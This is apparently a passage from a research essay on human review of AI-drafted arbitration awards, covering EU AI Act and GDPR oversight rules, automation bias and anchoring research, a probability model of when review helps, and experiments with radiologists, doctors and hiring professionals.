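Deployers must also monitor the system. If they have reason to think that using it as instructed presents a risk of the kind the Act defines, they must suspend its use and inform the provider and the authorities. They must keep the automatic logs they control for at least six months. A log might show that an arbitrator had a forty-page draft open for four minutes before approving it. But the vendor may control the logs if the tool runs on its servers, and the winning party may seek enforcement long after six months have passed.

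A further duty is to tell people that a high-risk system is being used in a decision about them. It covers only natural persons, so a roofer trading under their own name could rely on it, but two companies in the same dispute could not.

After the award, a party might invoke the right to an explanation under *Article 86* of the AI Act, as published by the European Commission. If a deployer bases a decision on a high-risk system's output, a person affected by it can ask the deployer for the main elements of the decision and the role the AI played. The decision must have legal effects or affect the person in a similarly significant way, and the person must consider that it harms their health, safety or fundamental rights.

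Awards usually contain reasons already, so the new information in an Article 86 explanation would be the AI's role. A losing subcontractor might learn that the software proposed the outcome and that the arbitrator changed one paragraph. Article 86 would not entitle the subcontractor to the draft or to a new decision. It is unclear whether a company counts as an affected person, because Article 86, unlike Article 26, does not say "natural person". National law can also create exceptions, and arbitrators would probably invoke the confidentiality of their deliberations. AlgoSoc, a Dutch research programme on algorithms in society, expects the right to have limited practical effect because Article 86 applies only where no other EU law provides the right, and data protection law already contains an equivalent one.

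These provisions might matter more in court than in a request to the arbitrator. Ezzatollah Pabakhsh (2025), then a master's student at the University of Antwerp, imagines a Belgian and a German company that arbitrate in the United States. The tribunal relies on an opaque AI tool, does not disclose how much, and leaves no evidence of human oversight. Citing Articles 13, 14 and 86, he argues that a Belgian court could refuse to enforce the award because it lacks proper reasons, departs from the agreed procedure or violates public policy. The scenario favours his argument because it combines several serious defects. Enforcement would be much harder to resist if the award gave full reasons and the parties had accepted the arbitrator's use of AI, even if the arbitrator had reviewed the draft badly.

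### Two other EU rules on human involvement

Article 22 of the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, gives people a right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. An organisation could try to get around this rule by adding a person who approves everything. Anticipating this, a body representing the EU's data protection authorities stated in 2018 that human oversight must be "meaningful, rather than just a token gesture" (Green, 2021, *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*).

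The Court of Justice went further in its 2023 SCHUFA judgment (C-634/21). The case concerned a lender's use of a score from SCHUFA, a German credit agency that rates how likely people are to pay their debts. Laux and Ruschemeier read the judgment to mean that a final decision counts as automated if it was decisively based on an automated one, even if the person responsible had real power to decide differently. They conclude that a company could comply with the AI Act's oversight rules and still make an automated decision under Article 22 of the GDPR.

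This could affect an arbitrator who nearly always signs what the software proposes. If the draft in effect determines the result, an individual respondent could argue that the software made the decision. An arbitrator who had studied the submissions and reached an independent view would have a good answer, but might find that hard to prove from the signed award alone. SCHUFA is also an imperfect precedent, because there one company produced the score and another used it, while in an arbitration the draft and the review may be parts of the same procedure.

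Article 22 protects only individuals whose personal data the system processes, so most disputes between companies fall outside it. It also has exceptions, for instance where the person consents or the decision is necessary for a contract. Parties who opt in to AI-led arbitration may well have given that consent.

*Constitutive vs. Corrective* argues that Article 14 may protect people better than the wording of Article 22. Article 22 seems to require a human in the loop, someone who takes part in each decision. Article 14 requires effective supervision by someone who can intervene, which the paper regards as a separate role. The distinction helps with a system that acts by itself while a person watches. It fits arbitration less well, because no award exists until an arbitrator signs it, so the same person both decides and oversees. An arbitrator who fails to oversee the tool still appears,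 from outside, to have decided the case.

The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2025/2647* (2025) will give parties to consumer disputes something more direct, the right to request human review of an automated outcome. The reviewer must come from the body that handled the dispute and meet the directive's standards of expertise, independence and impartiality. Purely administrative or technical automation does not trigger the right. Governments have until 20 March 2028 to write the changes into national law, and the rules apply from 20 September 2028, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Directive (EU) 2025/2647 amending Directive 2013/11/EU on alternative dispute resolution*.

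A homeowner in a dispute with a roofer before such a body could use this right, but the subcontractor and the main contractor could not, because the directive excludes disputes between traders. The right's advantage over Article 14 is that the review comes after the outcome, when a dissatisfied party can point to a specific mistake, such as a missed exhibit. That gives the reviewer a much easier starting point than a forty-page draft with no known errors. The weakness is that a party has to request the review, and Green criticizes similar rights elsewhere because many people lack the knowledge or means to use them. The directive also does not require the reviewer to be new to the case or to decide it afresh, so a brief second look at the same draft might satisfy it.

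### Enforcing awareness of a bias

Laux and Ruschemeier mainly criticise the Act for naming automation bias without saying how to establish that it has occurred. They believe the Act is the first EU law to mention a cognitive bias explicitly. During the legislative process, the European Parliament cited experiments and warned that people may trust AI more than their own judgement. The final recitals omit this explanation, leaving a short definition in Article 14.

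Awareness is a state of mind that is hard to infer from a single decision. An arbitrator who accepts thirty days of delay may have trusted the software too much, or read exhibit 14 and concluded that the extension was conditional. Psychologists usually need many decisions to show a bias, and re-enacting an arbitration as an experiment would be slow and expensive. Laux and Ruschemeier therefore expect litigants to rely on experts who examine the conditions of the review, such as the warnings the overseer received and the time each decision took.

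They add that legal proceedings have no correct answer independent of the procedure itself, so a judgment can only be assessed through another legal procedure. If a draft prefers one side's evidence, then, nobody can prove that the preference was wrong. The other errors in the roofing draft are much easier to prove, because anyone can check whether a precedent exists or whether exhibit 14 extends the deadline. A provider could plant such errors in test files and count how many arbitrators find them, without first settling who ought to win.

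Another criticism is that the provider has the duty to enable awareness of automation bias, although the deployer controls many of its causes, including workload, training and the working environment. Laux and Ruschemeier would read the competence requirement in Article 26 together with Article 14, so that deployers also have to enable awareness of the causes they control. That reading is plausible, though the text does not state it. In arbitration, if only the arbitrator counts as the deployer at the review stage, the arbitrator would have this duty without controlling the workload, because the institution sets the deadline and the fee.

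Article 14 partly solves this problem by allowing a provider to identify measures for the deployer to carry out, and Article 26 requires the deployer to follow the provider's instructions. An institution that builds a drafting tool could specify a minimum review period or require the arbitrator to write a preliminary view before opening the draft. However, a provider does not have to choose such demanding measures unless a regulator accepts that oversight would be ineffective without them.

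Laux and Ruschemeier also worry that a provider afraid of breaching Article 14 might design its tool to make overseers doubt good outputs. The Act doesn't mention biases against algorithms, such as algorithm aversion, the tendency to distrust an algorithm even when it is more accurate than a person. They suggest that the legislators may have preferred human mistakes to machine control. That preference is hard to defend in arbitration. If the draft correctly allows the $26,000 for extra work and a suspicious arbitrator strikes it out, the subcontractor loses as much as if the software had made the mistake and the arbitrator had missed it.

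### Whether oversight rules make bad systems respectable

Ben Green's objection would apply even if the law specified exactly how to measure automation bias. He surveyed 41 laws, proposals and policy documents on human oversight of government algorithms. Twenty restricted solely automated decisions, fourteen emphasised human discretion and seven demanded "meaningful" involvement. None of those seven defined "meaningful", but he found three recurring components: people should be able to disagree with the algorithm, understand it and avoid depending on it. Article 14 includes all three in its list of abilities. Green's survey covered the Commission's 2021 proposal for the AI Act, but not the final text.

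Green says most research suggests that people cannot reliably perform the oversight these policies expect. He argues that the policies also do harm by treating that oversight as a reason to permit the algorithm. Governments then feel safe adopting faulty systems, and vendors and agencies can shift the blame to the person who was supposed to catch the errors.

In arbitration, an institution could promote AI-drafted awards as safe because an experienced arbitrator signs them. The arbitrator might have little time to review a draft and find little wrong with it. If the award turned out to be bad, the institution could point out that the arbitrator had full authority to change it.

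The best legal reply is that the Act does not rely on oversight alone. Article 14(2) aims oversight particularly at risks that persist after the provider has met the other requirements, including risk management and accuracy. IAPP's *EU AI Act shines light on human oversight needs* also says oversight is not meant to be a catch-all for managing risk. A provider whose tool regularly invented precedents could not excuse the inventions by saying that arbitrators were expected to look them up. Similarly, the Commission's draft guidelines do not exempt a drafting tool merely because a human reviews its output.

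This answers the charge that the Act accepts any system with a human attached, but it is a weaker answer to the claim about human ability. If the other safeguards work, they will remove the common and obvious errors first. The arbitrator will receive drafts that are usually right, with occasional mistakes that the provider's tests did not find. Those may be the hardest for a reviewer to notice.

Another reply is that Green's evidence comes mostly from tasks unlike an arbitrator's. A judge who sees a risk score has to predict whether a defendant will be arrested again, and no document in the file contains the answer. An arbitrator can check much of a draft against the exhibits. Green says that much of his analysis also applies outside government, but whether it applies to arbitrators is an empirical question. His objection is strongest when the arbitrator's task is most like the judge's, such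 as deciding how much weight a witness's emails deserve.

Green would keep human oversight, but he would require an agency to justify its use of an algorithm in writing, with evidence that the proposed oversight works, and to obtain public review and approval before using the algorithm. The AI Act requires part of this. A provider must document its system and declare that it complies, but it makes that assessment itself, without a public vote. In private arbitration, the nearest equivalent to public approval is the parties' consent, which means less if nobody has told them how often the reviewers catch a wrong draft.

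## Theory: why reviewers miss errors and when review helps

An arbitrator can have the competence, training and authority that Article 26 requires and still sign a draft with a serious error. Psychologists have studied failures like this for decades, mostly in aviation and medicine, and have several explanations, each of which fits some errors in a draft award better than others. Reviewers also change things that were right, so review can leave awards worse than the drafts, and a short calculation shows when this happens.

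### Complacency and automation bias

In this research, complacency means that a person no longer monitors a machine closely enough. Parasuraman and Manzey's review of the experiments, *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010), found that it occurs when people have several tasks at once and their manual work competes with the automated task for their attention. An arbitrator who reviews a draft while preparing for a hearing in another case is in this position, because the hearing still needs preparation and the draft already looks finished.

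Automation bias is the tendency to rely on a machine's answer instead of looking for oneself. *Michael is better than Mehmet*, an article on algorithmic advice in hiring, gives the definition by Mosier and colleagues, who describe the use of automated cues as a "heuristic replacement for vigilant information seeking and processing". This bias leads to commission errors, in which people follow wrong advice, and omission errors, in which they miss a problem because the machine did not flag it. In the roofing dispute, an arbitrator would make a commission error by adopting the draft's thirty days of delay, and an omission error by never considering waiver because the draft does not mention it.

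Researchers mostly studied complacency and automation bias separately until Parasuraman and Manzey explained both in terms of attention. In *Complacency and Automation Bias in the Use of Imperfect Automation*, Wickens, Clegg and colleagues still find it useful to separate them. They studied what happens when automation first fails after a long run of correct performance, and linked wrong advice to automation bias and missing advice to complacency. An arbitrator who has received a dozen sound drafts from an AI system is in much the same situation.

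Complacent reviewers are most likely to miss an argument the draft omits or an exhibit it never cites, because the draft has no sentence about either for them to check. Some evidence suggests that omissions are the more common failure. *Automation bias in electronic prescribing* reports an experiment in which participants whose software was wrong made somewhat more omission errors than commission errors, but the difference was statistically significant in only one of three conditions.

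### Anchoring on a finished draft

In 1974 Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman described anchoring, in which people start from the first figure they see and adjust away from it, but not far enough. *Deciding Fast and Slow* (2020) applies the idea to decisions made with AI and draws on two explanations for why people adjust too little. The first is that mental load and time pressure limit the adjustment. The second is that people stop early as a rational trade-off between time and accuracy. Under either explanation, an arbitrator with five business days will tend to stay closer to an AI draft than one with five weeks.

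Suppose the roofing contractor did approve the extra work, but the parties never agreed a price. Working from the invoices alone, an arbitrator might value it at $19,000. If the figure in the software's draft is $26,000, the same arbitrator may find it a little high and settle on $23,000. Anyone reading the file would see that the arbitrator had corrected the software, but the award would still be $4,000 more than the arbitrator would have decided independently.

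A draft can also anchor the structure of the reasoning. *How Do Novice Describers Edit AI Drafts?* (2026), a study of people who write audio descriptions of videos, notes the risk that editors accept flawed text or edit it lightly when they should reconstruct it. If a draft award covers only whether the contractor gave written approval, an arbitrator will probably edit that analysis, even though the necessary correction might be to add the question of waiver.

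Anchoring is strongest where the record does not settle the answer, so it probably hides biased weighing of evidence better than it hides any other error in a draft. No exhibit shows how much weight the site diary deserves, and the arbitrator has only the draft's assessment to look at. By contrast, the arbitrator can calculate that twelve days at $1,500 a day come to $18,000, whatever figure they saw first.

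### When errors are rare

People also miss a larger share of errors when errors are rare. The best evidence comes from visual search, in which people look for a target such as a weapon in an X-ray of a suitcase. When Wolfe and colleagues reduced the share of images containing a target from 50% to 1%, the share of targets missed rose from 7% to 30%, according to *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect*. Expertise does not seem to eliminate the effect, since *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* cites studies that found it among trained radiologists and airport screeners.

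Psychologists disagree about why people miss rare targets. *Self-Generated Expectations of Hazard Prevalence Affect Virtual Search and Rescue* mentions two possibilities, that people demand stronger evidence before they call something a target and that they stop searching too early. Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026), in *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, attribute most misses to drifting attention, based on an experiment with 60 people. An arbitrator who has looked up two hundred genuine citations could miss a fake one by deciding that an odd-looking case name is probably fine, skipping the last ten authorities, or looking at the page while their mind is elsewhere.

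Reviewing a draft award resembles reading a medical image in that both stay in view until the reviewer moves on. *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception* points this out about screening images, whereas much of the older research on vigilance used signals that appeared briefly and vanished. An important difference is volume. Radiologists read enough images to learn from experience how rare cancers are, while an arbitrator may review only a few AI drafts a year. The arbitrator's expectations would therefore come largely from what the institution or vendor claims, and *Self-Generated Expectations* notes that expectations based on instructions affect search differently from those based on experience.

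Invented precedents are probably hardest to catch when they are rare, because each genuine citation the arbitrator looks up makes the next check seem less worthwhile. *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (2024) similarly warns that failures are particularly hard to detect in highly reliable systems. If a provider removes most of its tool's hallucinations, reviewers may therefore be more likely to miss the ones that remain.

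### The cost of checking against the record

*Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues, 2022) argues that relying too much on AI is partly a choice, in which people weigh the effort of checking against what they gain from being right. Across five studies, 731 participants looked for the exit of a maze with help from a simulated AI. Showing an explanation with the AI's answer did not reduce overreliance in easy mazes, but it did in hard ones, because checking the explanation took much less effort than solving the maze. Participants also relied less on wrong answers when the explanation was easier to follow or when a correct answer earned them more money.

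The result about money may not generalise. In *Bias in the Loop*, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) asked 2,784 people to review emissions figures from company reports, presented as the work of an AI. A 75 pence bonus for the most accurate tenth of reviewers made no real difference, perhaps because it was too small or because reviewers were already doing their best. Effort did matter. Reviewers who had to supply the right figure whenever they rejected one rejected fewer figures, including fewer of the wrong ones. An arbitrator faces more work than this, since rejecting a finding can mean rewriting every paragraph that depends on it.

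The errors in an award that are easiest to miss are those that take the most work to check. False findings that something is absent from the file come first, because checking them requires a search of the whole file, and sums with a wrong input come second. An arbitrator who has clicked through forty accurate citations may feel that they have verified the draft, even though they have checked only the easy part.

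*Looks Fine to Me* (2026), a study of how people supervise AI agents, found people weighing much the same things outside the laboratory. Participants adjusted their checking to the stakes, the time available, their interest in the task and their confidence in the AI. Some deliberately left low-priority work unchecked, while other lapses went unnoticed at the time. This is mostly a sensible way to allocate attention, but it assumes that the checker also bears the consequences of a mistake. In the roofing dispute, the subcontractor bears them, and the arbitrator earns the same fee whether or not the award contains a mistake.

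### Fluent text as a sign of correctness

Clear writing used to be modest evidence of careful thought, because a person who had not understood a case usually struggled to write about it well. Language models write fluently whether or not the content is right. Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues studied how people judge such writing in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (2024). They asked people to estimate from a model's explanation how likely its answer was to be correct. The estimates tended to be too high, and longer explanations made people more confident even when the answers were no more accurate. The participants mostly lacked expertise in the subjects, whereas a construction arbitrator has more to go on than the prose. However, the models tested (GPT-3.5, PaLM2 and GPT-4o) are old, and newer ones write more convincingly.

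Explanations and source passages, like style, can create false confidence. In *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness* (2023), people checked claims using AI explanations, retrieved source passages or both. Even when they judged a claim wrongly, their average confidence was above 0.6 on a scale from 0 to 1, and it was higher with retrieved passages than with explanations alone. Footnotes to the record could have a similar effect on an arbitrator, even when they do not support the sentence they are attached to.

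Professional experience may offer some protection against missed errors. *Accepted with Minor Revisions* (2025) found that researchers rated AI-written abstracts as more readable than human ones and on average edited them less, but authors with doctorates edited them more. This is encouraging for arbitrators, who have long experience reading legal prose, but more editing does not necessarily mean better correction. A lawyer can improve a draft's wording without noticing that it applies the wrong law.

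In a fluently written draft, the wrong legal test is the hardest error to notice, because nothing in the wording suggests that the governing law requires a different one. Reviewers showed a similar pattern in Beck and colleagues' much simpler task, where they caught 82% of misspelled figures but only 31% of errors that required an understanding of the rules.

### When review reduces errors

These mechanisms explain why reviewers miss errors, but not whether review is worth having. Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026), in *Keeping an Eye on AI*, note that human oversight can itself introduce inaccuracies. The EDPS (2025), the EU's data protection supervisor, calls oversight effective only if it has a tangible, positive impact on outcomes. A model with four probabilities makes that standard precise:

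- **e** is the probability that a draft is wrong.
- **d** is the probability that the reviewer detects a wrong draft.
- **c** is the probability that the reviewer, having detected it, corrects it properly.
- **f** is the probability that the reviewer spoils a correct draft.

A wrong draft becomes a correct award only if the reviewer both detects and properly corrects it, which happens with probability *dc*. Wrong drafts that stay wrong therefore make up *e*(1 − *dc*) of all awards. Correct drafts make up 1 − *e* of the total, and the reviewer spoils a fraction *f* of them. Adding the two gives

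final error rate = *e*(1 − *dc*) + (1 − *e*)*f*

Without review, the error rate would be *e*. Review therefore helps only if *edc* is greater than (1 − *e*)*f*, that is, if the reviewer repairs more drafts than they spoil.

A hypothetical reviewer detects half of the wrong drafts (*d* = 0.5), properly corrects four-fifths of those (*c* = 0.8) and introduces errors into 3% of the correct ones (*f* = 0.03). Nobody has measured these values for arbitrators, so they are only illustrative. The table shows the results when this reviewer handles 2,000 drafts from each of two systems.

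| | Weaker system (*e* = 0.10) | Better system (*e* = 0.05) |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong drafts | 200 | 100 |
| Wrong drafts properly corrected | 80 | 40 |
| Correct drafts spoiled | 54 | 57 |
| Wrong awards after review | 174 | 117 |
| Final error rate | 8.7% | 5.85% |

With the weaker system, review reduces the error rate from 10% to 8.7%. With the better one, it raises the rate from 5% to 5.85%. The reviewer is equally careful in both cases, but the better system produces half as many errors to fix and slightly more correct drafts to spoil. Review breaks even when the system's error rate is *f*/(*f* + *dc*), or about 7%. For a system that is wrong only 1% of the time, this reviewer would more than triple the error rate, to about 3.6%.

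The more accurate the system, the better the reviewer must be for review to improve accuracy. At *e* = 0.05, the reviewer would have to detect more than 71% of wrong drafts or spoil fewer than about 2.1% of correct ones. This is not a reason to choose the weaker system, which still produces more wrong awards after review.

According to *Transparent systems, opaque results*, people depend more on automation as it becomes more reliable, but by less than the added reliability warrants. As the system improves, reviewers should therefore leave more of its drafts alone and *f* should shrink, but some wrongful overrides would remain.

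### What the model leaves out

The worked example's most doubtful assumption is that *d* and *f* stay fixed while *e* changes. *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems* (Langer, Baum and Schlicker, 2024) analyses oversight with signal detection theory, which distinguishes between how well a person can tell good outputs from bad ones and how much suspicion they need before objecting. A reviewer who objects more readily, without getting better at telling good drafts from bad, will catch more errors but also spoil more correct drafts.

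Experiments show this trade-off. When Beck and colleagues required reviewers to supply a correction, the reviewers accepted more wrong figures but rejected fewer right ones, and their overall accuracy hardly changed. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* describes seven attempts to reduce missed targets. Only one worked, a burst of frequent targets with feedback, and it also increased false alarms.

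The trade-off matters for the better system because rare errors may make reviewers less likely to object to any draft, good or bad. *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) studies the effect as a shift of this kind. Suppose that at *e* = 0.05 detection falls to 0.3 and wrongful overrides fall to 1%. The final error rate is then 4.75%, so the review helps slightly. If wrongful overrides stay at 3% instead, the rate is 6.65%, and the review does harm. Whether a reviewer harms a good system therefore depends on how often they override good drafts, which has been studied less than missed errors.

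The model also weights all errors equally. With the better system, the reviewer corrects errors in 40 drafts and introduces errors in 57. The review would still be worthwhile if the average corrected error did more than about 1.4 times as much harm as the average new one. That could easily be the case if the reviewer restores arguments the draft ignored and the new errors only trim a defensible award of costs. The new errors could equally be the more harmful ones, if the reviewer fixes the arithmetic but substitutes a worse view of the law.

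Errors may not be independent either. If the software applies the wrong test for waiver in every case, only arbitrators who know the right test will catch the error, and they will catch it every time. Detection might average 50% across the roster, but a party's chances would depend almost entirely on who reviewed the draft. A lack of independence also weakens the protection of a three-person tribunal. If three arbitrators each had an independent 50% chance of noticing an error, at least one would notice it 87.5% of the time. If all three start from the same draft, it anchors them all, and the chance that any of them notices the error could be much closer to 50%.

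A draft can also contain several errors. If it has two, and the reviewer has an independent 40% chance of correcting each, the reviewer will correct both only 16% of the time. But an arbitrator who finds an obvious error, such as an invented precedent, may be alarmed enough to recheck everything, and so be more likely to find a subtle one.

Finally, the model assumes that every draft is either right or wrong. This works for a missed exhibit or a nonexistent case, but poorly for deciding how much weight to give the site diary, because two careful arbitrators could disagree and nobody could say which of them had made the draft worse.

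### Why override rates mislead

An override rate counts both the wrong drafts that reviewers detect and the correct drafts they spoil, so in the model it equals *ed* + (1 − *e*)*f*. The rate is ambiguous even when two groups review the same drafts, and harder to interpret when the quality of the drafts is also unknown.

Imagine two institutions whose arbitrators each wrongly change 3% of correct drafts. At the first, 10% of drafts are wrong and the arbitrators detect half of them. At the second, 5% are wrong and the arbitrators detect 97% of them. Both would report overrides in 7.7% of cases, but undetected errors would remain in 5% of drafts at the first and only 0.15% at the second.

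Experts would have to examine the drafts that the arbitrators left unchanged to see the difference. About one in 18 of those drafts would be wrong at the first institution, compared with about one in 600 at the second. Examining the overrides would not reveal the difference, because the overridden draft would be wrong in about 65% of cases at the first institution and about 63% at the second.

Changes over time are just as ambiguous. The first institution's rate would fall from 7.7% to about 5.4% if the software improved and the draft error rate halved, which would reduce undetected errors from 5% of drafts to 2.5%. The rate would fall by the same amount if arbitrators began to trust the software and detected only about a quarter of the wrong drafts, but undetected errors would then rise to more than 7% of drafts.

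## Experiments on reviewers outside law

Measuring how often reviewers catch errors requires knowing which outputs are wrong, so experimenters plant the errors themselves. They give people a decision to make, supply advice that is sometimes deliberately wrong, and count how often people follow it. The best experiments also include a group that receives no advice, because people who do badly with wrong advice might have done just as badly alone. Several well-known experiments leave this group out.

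### From flight simulators to mammograms

*Does automation bias decision-making?* (Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, 1999) compared people on a simulated flight task with and without a very reliable but imperfect computer that monitored the aircraft and recommended actions. According to Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics* (2000), 80 student volunteers took part, half of them with the computer. The students without it did better. A related report, *Automation*, found that people with an aid did slightly better as long as it worked, but when it failed to flag a problem, they missed events that people without an aid noticed. Similarly, an arbitrator who would have found exhibit 14 on an ordinary reading of the file might overlook it because a draft already exists.

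*Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes a 2023 experiment by Dratsch and colleagues. Twenty-seven radiologists read 50 mammograms and placed each in a category of BI-RADS, the standard scale for how suspicious a mammogram looks. Each image came with a suggested category, which the radiologists believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust. Of the next 40, 12 were wrong.

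*Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* used a smaller sample but included readings without AI. Nine readers examined 20 brain scans for aneurysms (bulges in an artery), once with AI and once without. The AI marked an aneurysm in some scans that had none. The table shows how often the radiologists chose the right category, and how often the brain-scan readers rated those scans as unremarkable.

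| Reader's experience | Mammograms, correct suggestion | Mammograms, wrong suggestion | Brain scans, no AI | Brain scans, false AI finding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% | 63.3% | 23.3% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% | 60.0% | 46.7% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% | 63.3% | 63.3% |

Experience helped in both experiments, but the most experienced radiologists still misread more than half of the mammograms that came with a wrong suggestion, whereas the most experienced brain-scan readers were unaffected. The difference could be chance, since each brain-scan figure rests on only 30 readings. It could also come from the tasks. A reader who knows the anatomy can see that a marked spot on a brain scan is harmless, but neighbouring BI-RADS categories for mammograms differ by degree, so a wrong suggestion can more easily change the answer. If the tasks explain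 the difference, a veteran arbitrator should be good at rejecting an AI's misreading of an exhibit and less good at resisting its slanted view of which witness to prefer.

The mammogram figures lack a baseline, but the inexperienced radiologists would very likely have been right more than a fifth of the time on their own. *Source-Dependent Deference in Medical Imaging Agents Under Falsified Findings* (2026) cites earlier research in which wrong prompts from detection software made readers miss cancers they had read correctly unaided. It also describes an experiment by Gaube and colleagues in which humans wrote all the advice, but the researchers labelled some of it as coming from an AI. Wrong advice reduced accuracy whatever the label. A bad memo from a tribunal's secretary could therefore mislead an arbitrator just as a bad AI draft could. AI does change how many arbitrators work from a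 finished draft and how many of those drafts share the same flaw.

### Doctors given flawed advice from a language model

An arbitrator reviews prose rather than a single category like a mammogram suggestion. A closer comparison is *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, a preprint on a randomised trial in Pakistan in the summer of 2025. All 44 doctors had completed a 20-hour course on AI that included how to evaluate its output critically. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult ChatGPT-4o's recommendations, conventional sources, or both. For half of the doctors, the researchers had inserted errors into three of the six recommendations.

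Blinded assessors scored the doctors' reasoning. Doctors given error-free recommendations averaged 84.9%, and those given flawed ones averaged 73.3%. Their first-choice diagnosis was right in 90.5% and 76.1% of cases, respectively. After statistical adjustment, the gap was 14.0 percentage points for reasoning and 18.3 for diagnosis.

These averages probably understate the effect of a wrong recommendation, because half of the recommendations in the flawed group were sound. If the doctors in that group did as well as the other group on the three sound cases, they would have scored about 62% on the three flawed ones, on either measure. NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* adds that only about 70% of participants consulted ChatGPT, so some doctors in the flawed group never saw the errors.

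Article 26 of the AI Act requires training for overseers, but twenty hours of training did not fully protect these doctors from the AI's errors. They might have done worse without it, but the trial had no untrained comparison group.

The trial also had no group without AI, so it cannot show whether flawed advice is worse than none. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* cites a simulated diagnostic study of 223 health professionals that included this comparison. Correct AI advice made an accurate decision much more likely, and wrong advice made accuracy significantly lower than it was without AI.

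ChatGPT-4o is an old model, but this matters less than usual because the researchers wrote the errors themselves. It is unclear whether a model's own mistakes are easier or harder to spot than planted ones. A later trial, *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, gave 72 trained doctors recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1, and three of the six again contained errors. It tested warnings, so every doctor saw flawed recommendations, and the results cannot show whether people resist errors better when they come from a newer model.

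### Hiring and lending professionals with a biased system

An error can also be a bias that affects many decisions. The Joint Research Centre, the European Commission's in-house science service, studied such bias with far more participants than the medical trials had.

In *The Impact of Human-AI Interaction on Discrimination* (Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, 2025), 528 members of the public acted as applicants. They did sums for five minutes and played a game in which they received a loan and decided how much to repay. The researchers trained AI models to predict these results from the applicants' characteristics. In the summer of 2023, 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany then each made twelve choices between two applicants. They earned more if the applicant they picked had done more sums or repaid more.

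About a third of the professionals decided alone. Another third saw grades from a "generic" model that used gender and nationality as inputs and favoured men and Germans. The rest saw grades from a "fair" model that used neither. The researchers told participants which model they had, and warned those with the generic one that relying on it might lead them to discriminate.

The professionals followed neither model closely. Even when the AI rated one applicant far above the other, they chose that applicant only about 55% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. Bankers with the generic model picked applicants who repaid 109.8 points on average, against 109.1 for bankers without AI. Accepting every recommendation would have raised the average to 119.8, though this figure may overstate the AI's performance because the team did not test the models on a separate group of applicants. Still, the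 professionals' own choices were no better than random, so they would have risked little by following the AI.

*Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, an earlier conference paper on the same experiment, concludes that the professionals showed algorithm aversion, not automation bias. Yet the generic model affected who was chosen. Italian applicants were chosen less often, and the shift was largest among Italian professionals, who had not been biased against Italians when they decided alone. The results on gender are less clear. According to the conference paper, a preference for women turned into a preference for men. The full report finds this reversal among male professionals, but overall it finds that the preference for women weakened without reversing.

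People can mostly ignore a system's recommendations and still absorb its bias. A recommendation that changes a few choices in every hundred barely shows in one person's decisions, but it pushes everyone in the same direction. Suppose a biased drafting tool changed the outcome of 5% of close construction cases in favour of the main contractor. An arbitrator with four such cases a year would notice nothing, yet over 1,000 close cases, 50 subcontractors would lose who would otherwise have won.

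The Commission's summaries, both from its EU Policy Lab, emphasise different parts of this result. *Fair decision making* (2024) reported that overseers "largely ignored AI advice", while *Understanding the impact of Human-AI interaction on discrimination* (2025) stressed that they were just as likely to follow an unfair system as a fair one. Both statements are accurate, but the second is easy to misread as a finding that people did what the AI advised.

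The professionals had a financial reason to accept the generic model's bias, because they earned money from performance and that model predicted performance better than the fair one. An arbitrator has no such reason to accept a slanted draft, which weakens the comparison with arbitration.

Professionals who said they had relied on the AI did not follow it more often than those who said they had not. This finding probably applies to arbitrators. If they have equally little insight into their own decisions, their sincere statement that a draft did not influence them is weak evidence that it didn't.

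The advice had a much more visible influence in a University of Washington experiment, covered in HCAMag's *Human decisions in recruitment mirror AI bias*. Participants chose three of five candidates to interview, first without AI and then with neutral, moderately biased or severely biased recommendations, and their choices came to mirror the bias. The result may differ from the European study's because the four qualified candidates had equal credentials, which left the recommendation to break the tie. An arbitrator is in a similar position when the contractor's site diary and the subcontractor's emails are equally credible.

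### When people discount the advice

Some experiments also count how often people reject correct advice. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) compared decisions made with AI advice by 1,592 members of the US general public and by cadets at the US Military Academy at West Point. The public followed wrong advice in 9.0% of trials and the cadets in 3.9%. Both groups rejected correct advice more often than they followed wrong advice.

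These percentages are shares of all trials, including those with correct advice. If the advice was wrong in only one trial in ten, 9% would mean that people followed wrong advice nearly every time they received it. How common each mistake is relative to the other also depends on how often the advice was right, because people can reject correct advice only when they receive it.

Specialists seem to hold on to an opinion once they have formed one. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), medical experts estimated the percentage of tumour cells in tissue samples, saw an AI estimate and could then revise their own. They moved across a 25% threshold to the AI's side in only 67 of 560 assessments. The change corrected a mistake in 29 of these and replaced a right answer with a wrong one in the other 38.

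Civil servants often use algorithms to help them make decisions about people, and researchers suspect that they follow the advice selectively, when it agrees with what they already believe. Saar Alon-Barkat and Madalina Busuioc tested this in a series of experiments in the Netherlands, published in 2023. Participants were no more likely to follow advice from an algorithm than the same advice from a human expert, which is evidence against a special deference to machines. In one experiment, participants were more likely to follow advice that matched a group stereotype. Civil servants in a later experiment did not show this bias, perhaps because a scandal over an algorithm used to check childcare benefits had just made Dutch officials wary of discrimination.

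Other work supports selective reliance. Selten, Robeer and Grimmelikhuijsen (2023) found that frontline officials trusted AI recommendations that confirmed their professional judgement. Gaudeul and colleagues similarly found that participants followed the generic model more often when its preferences matched their own.

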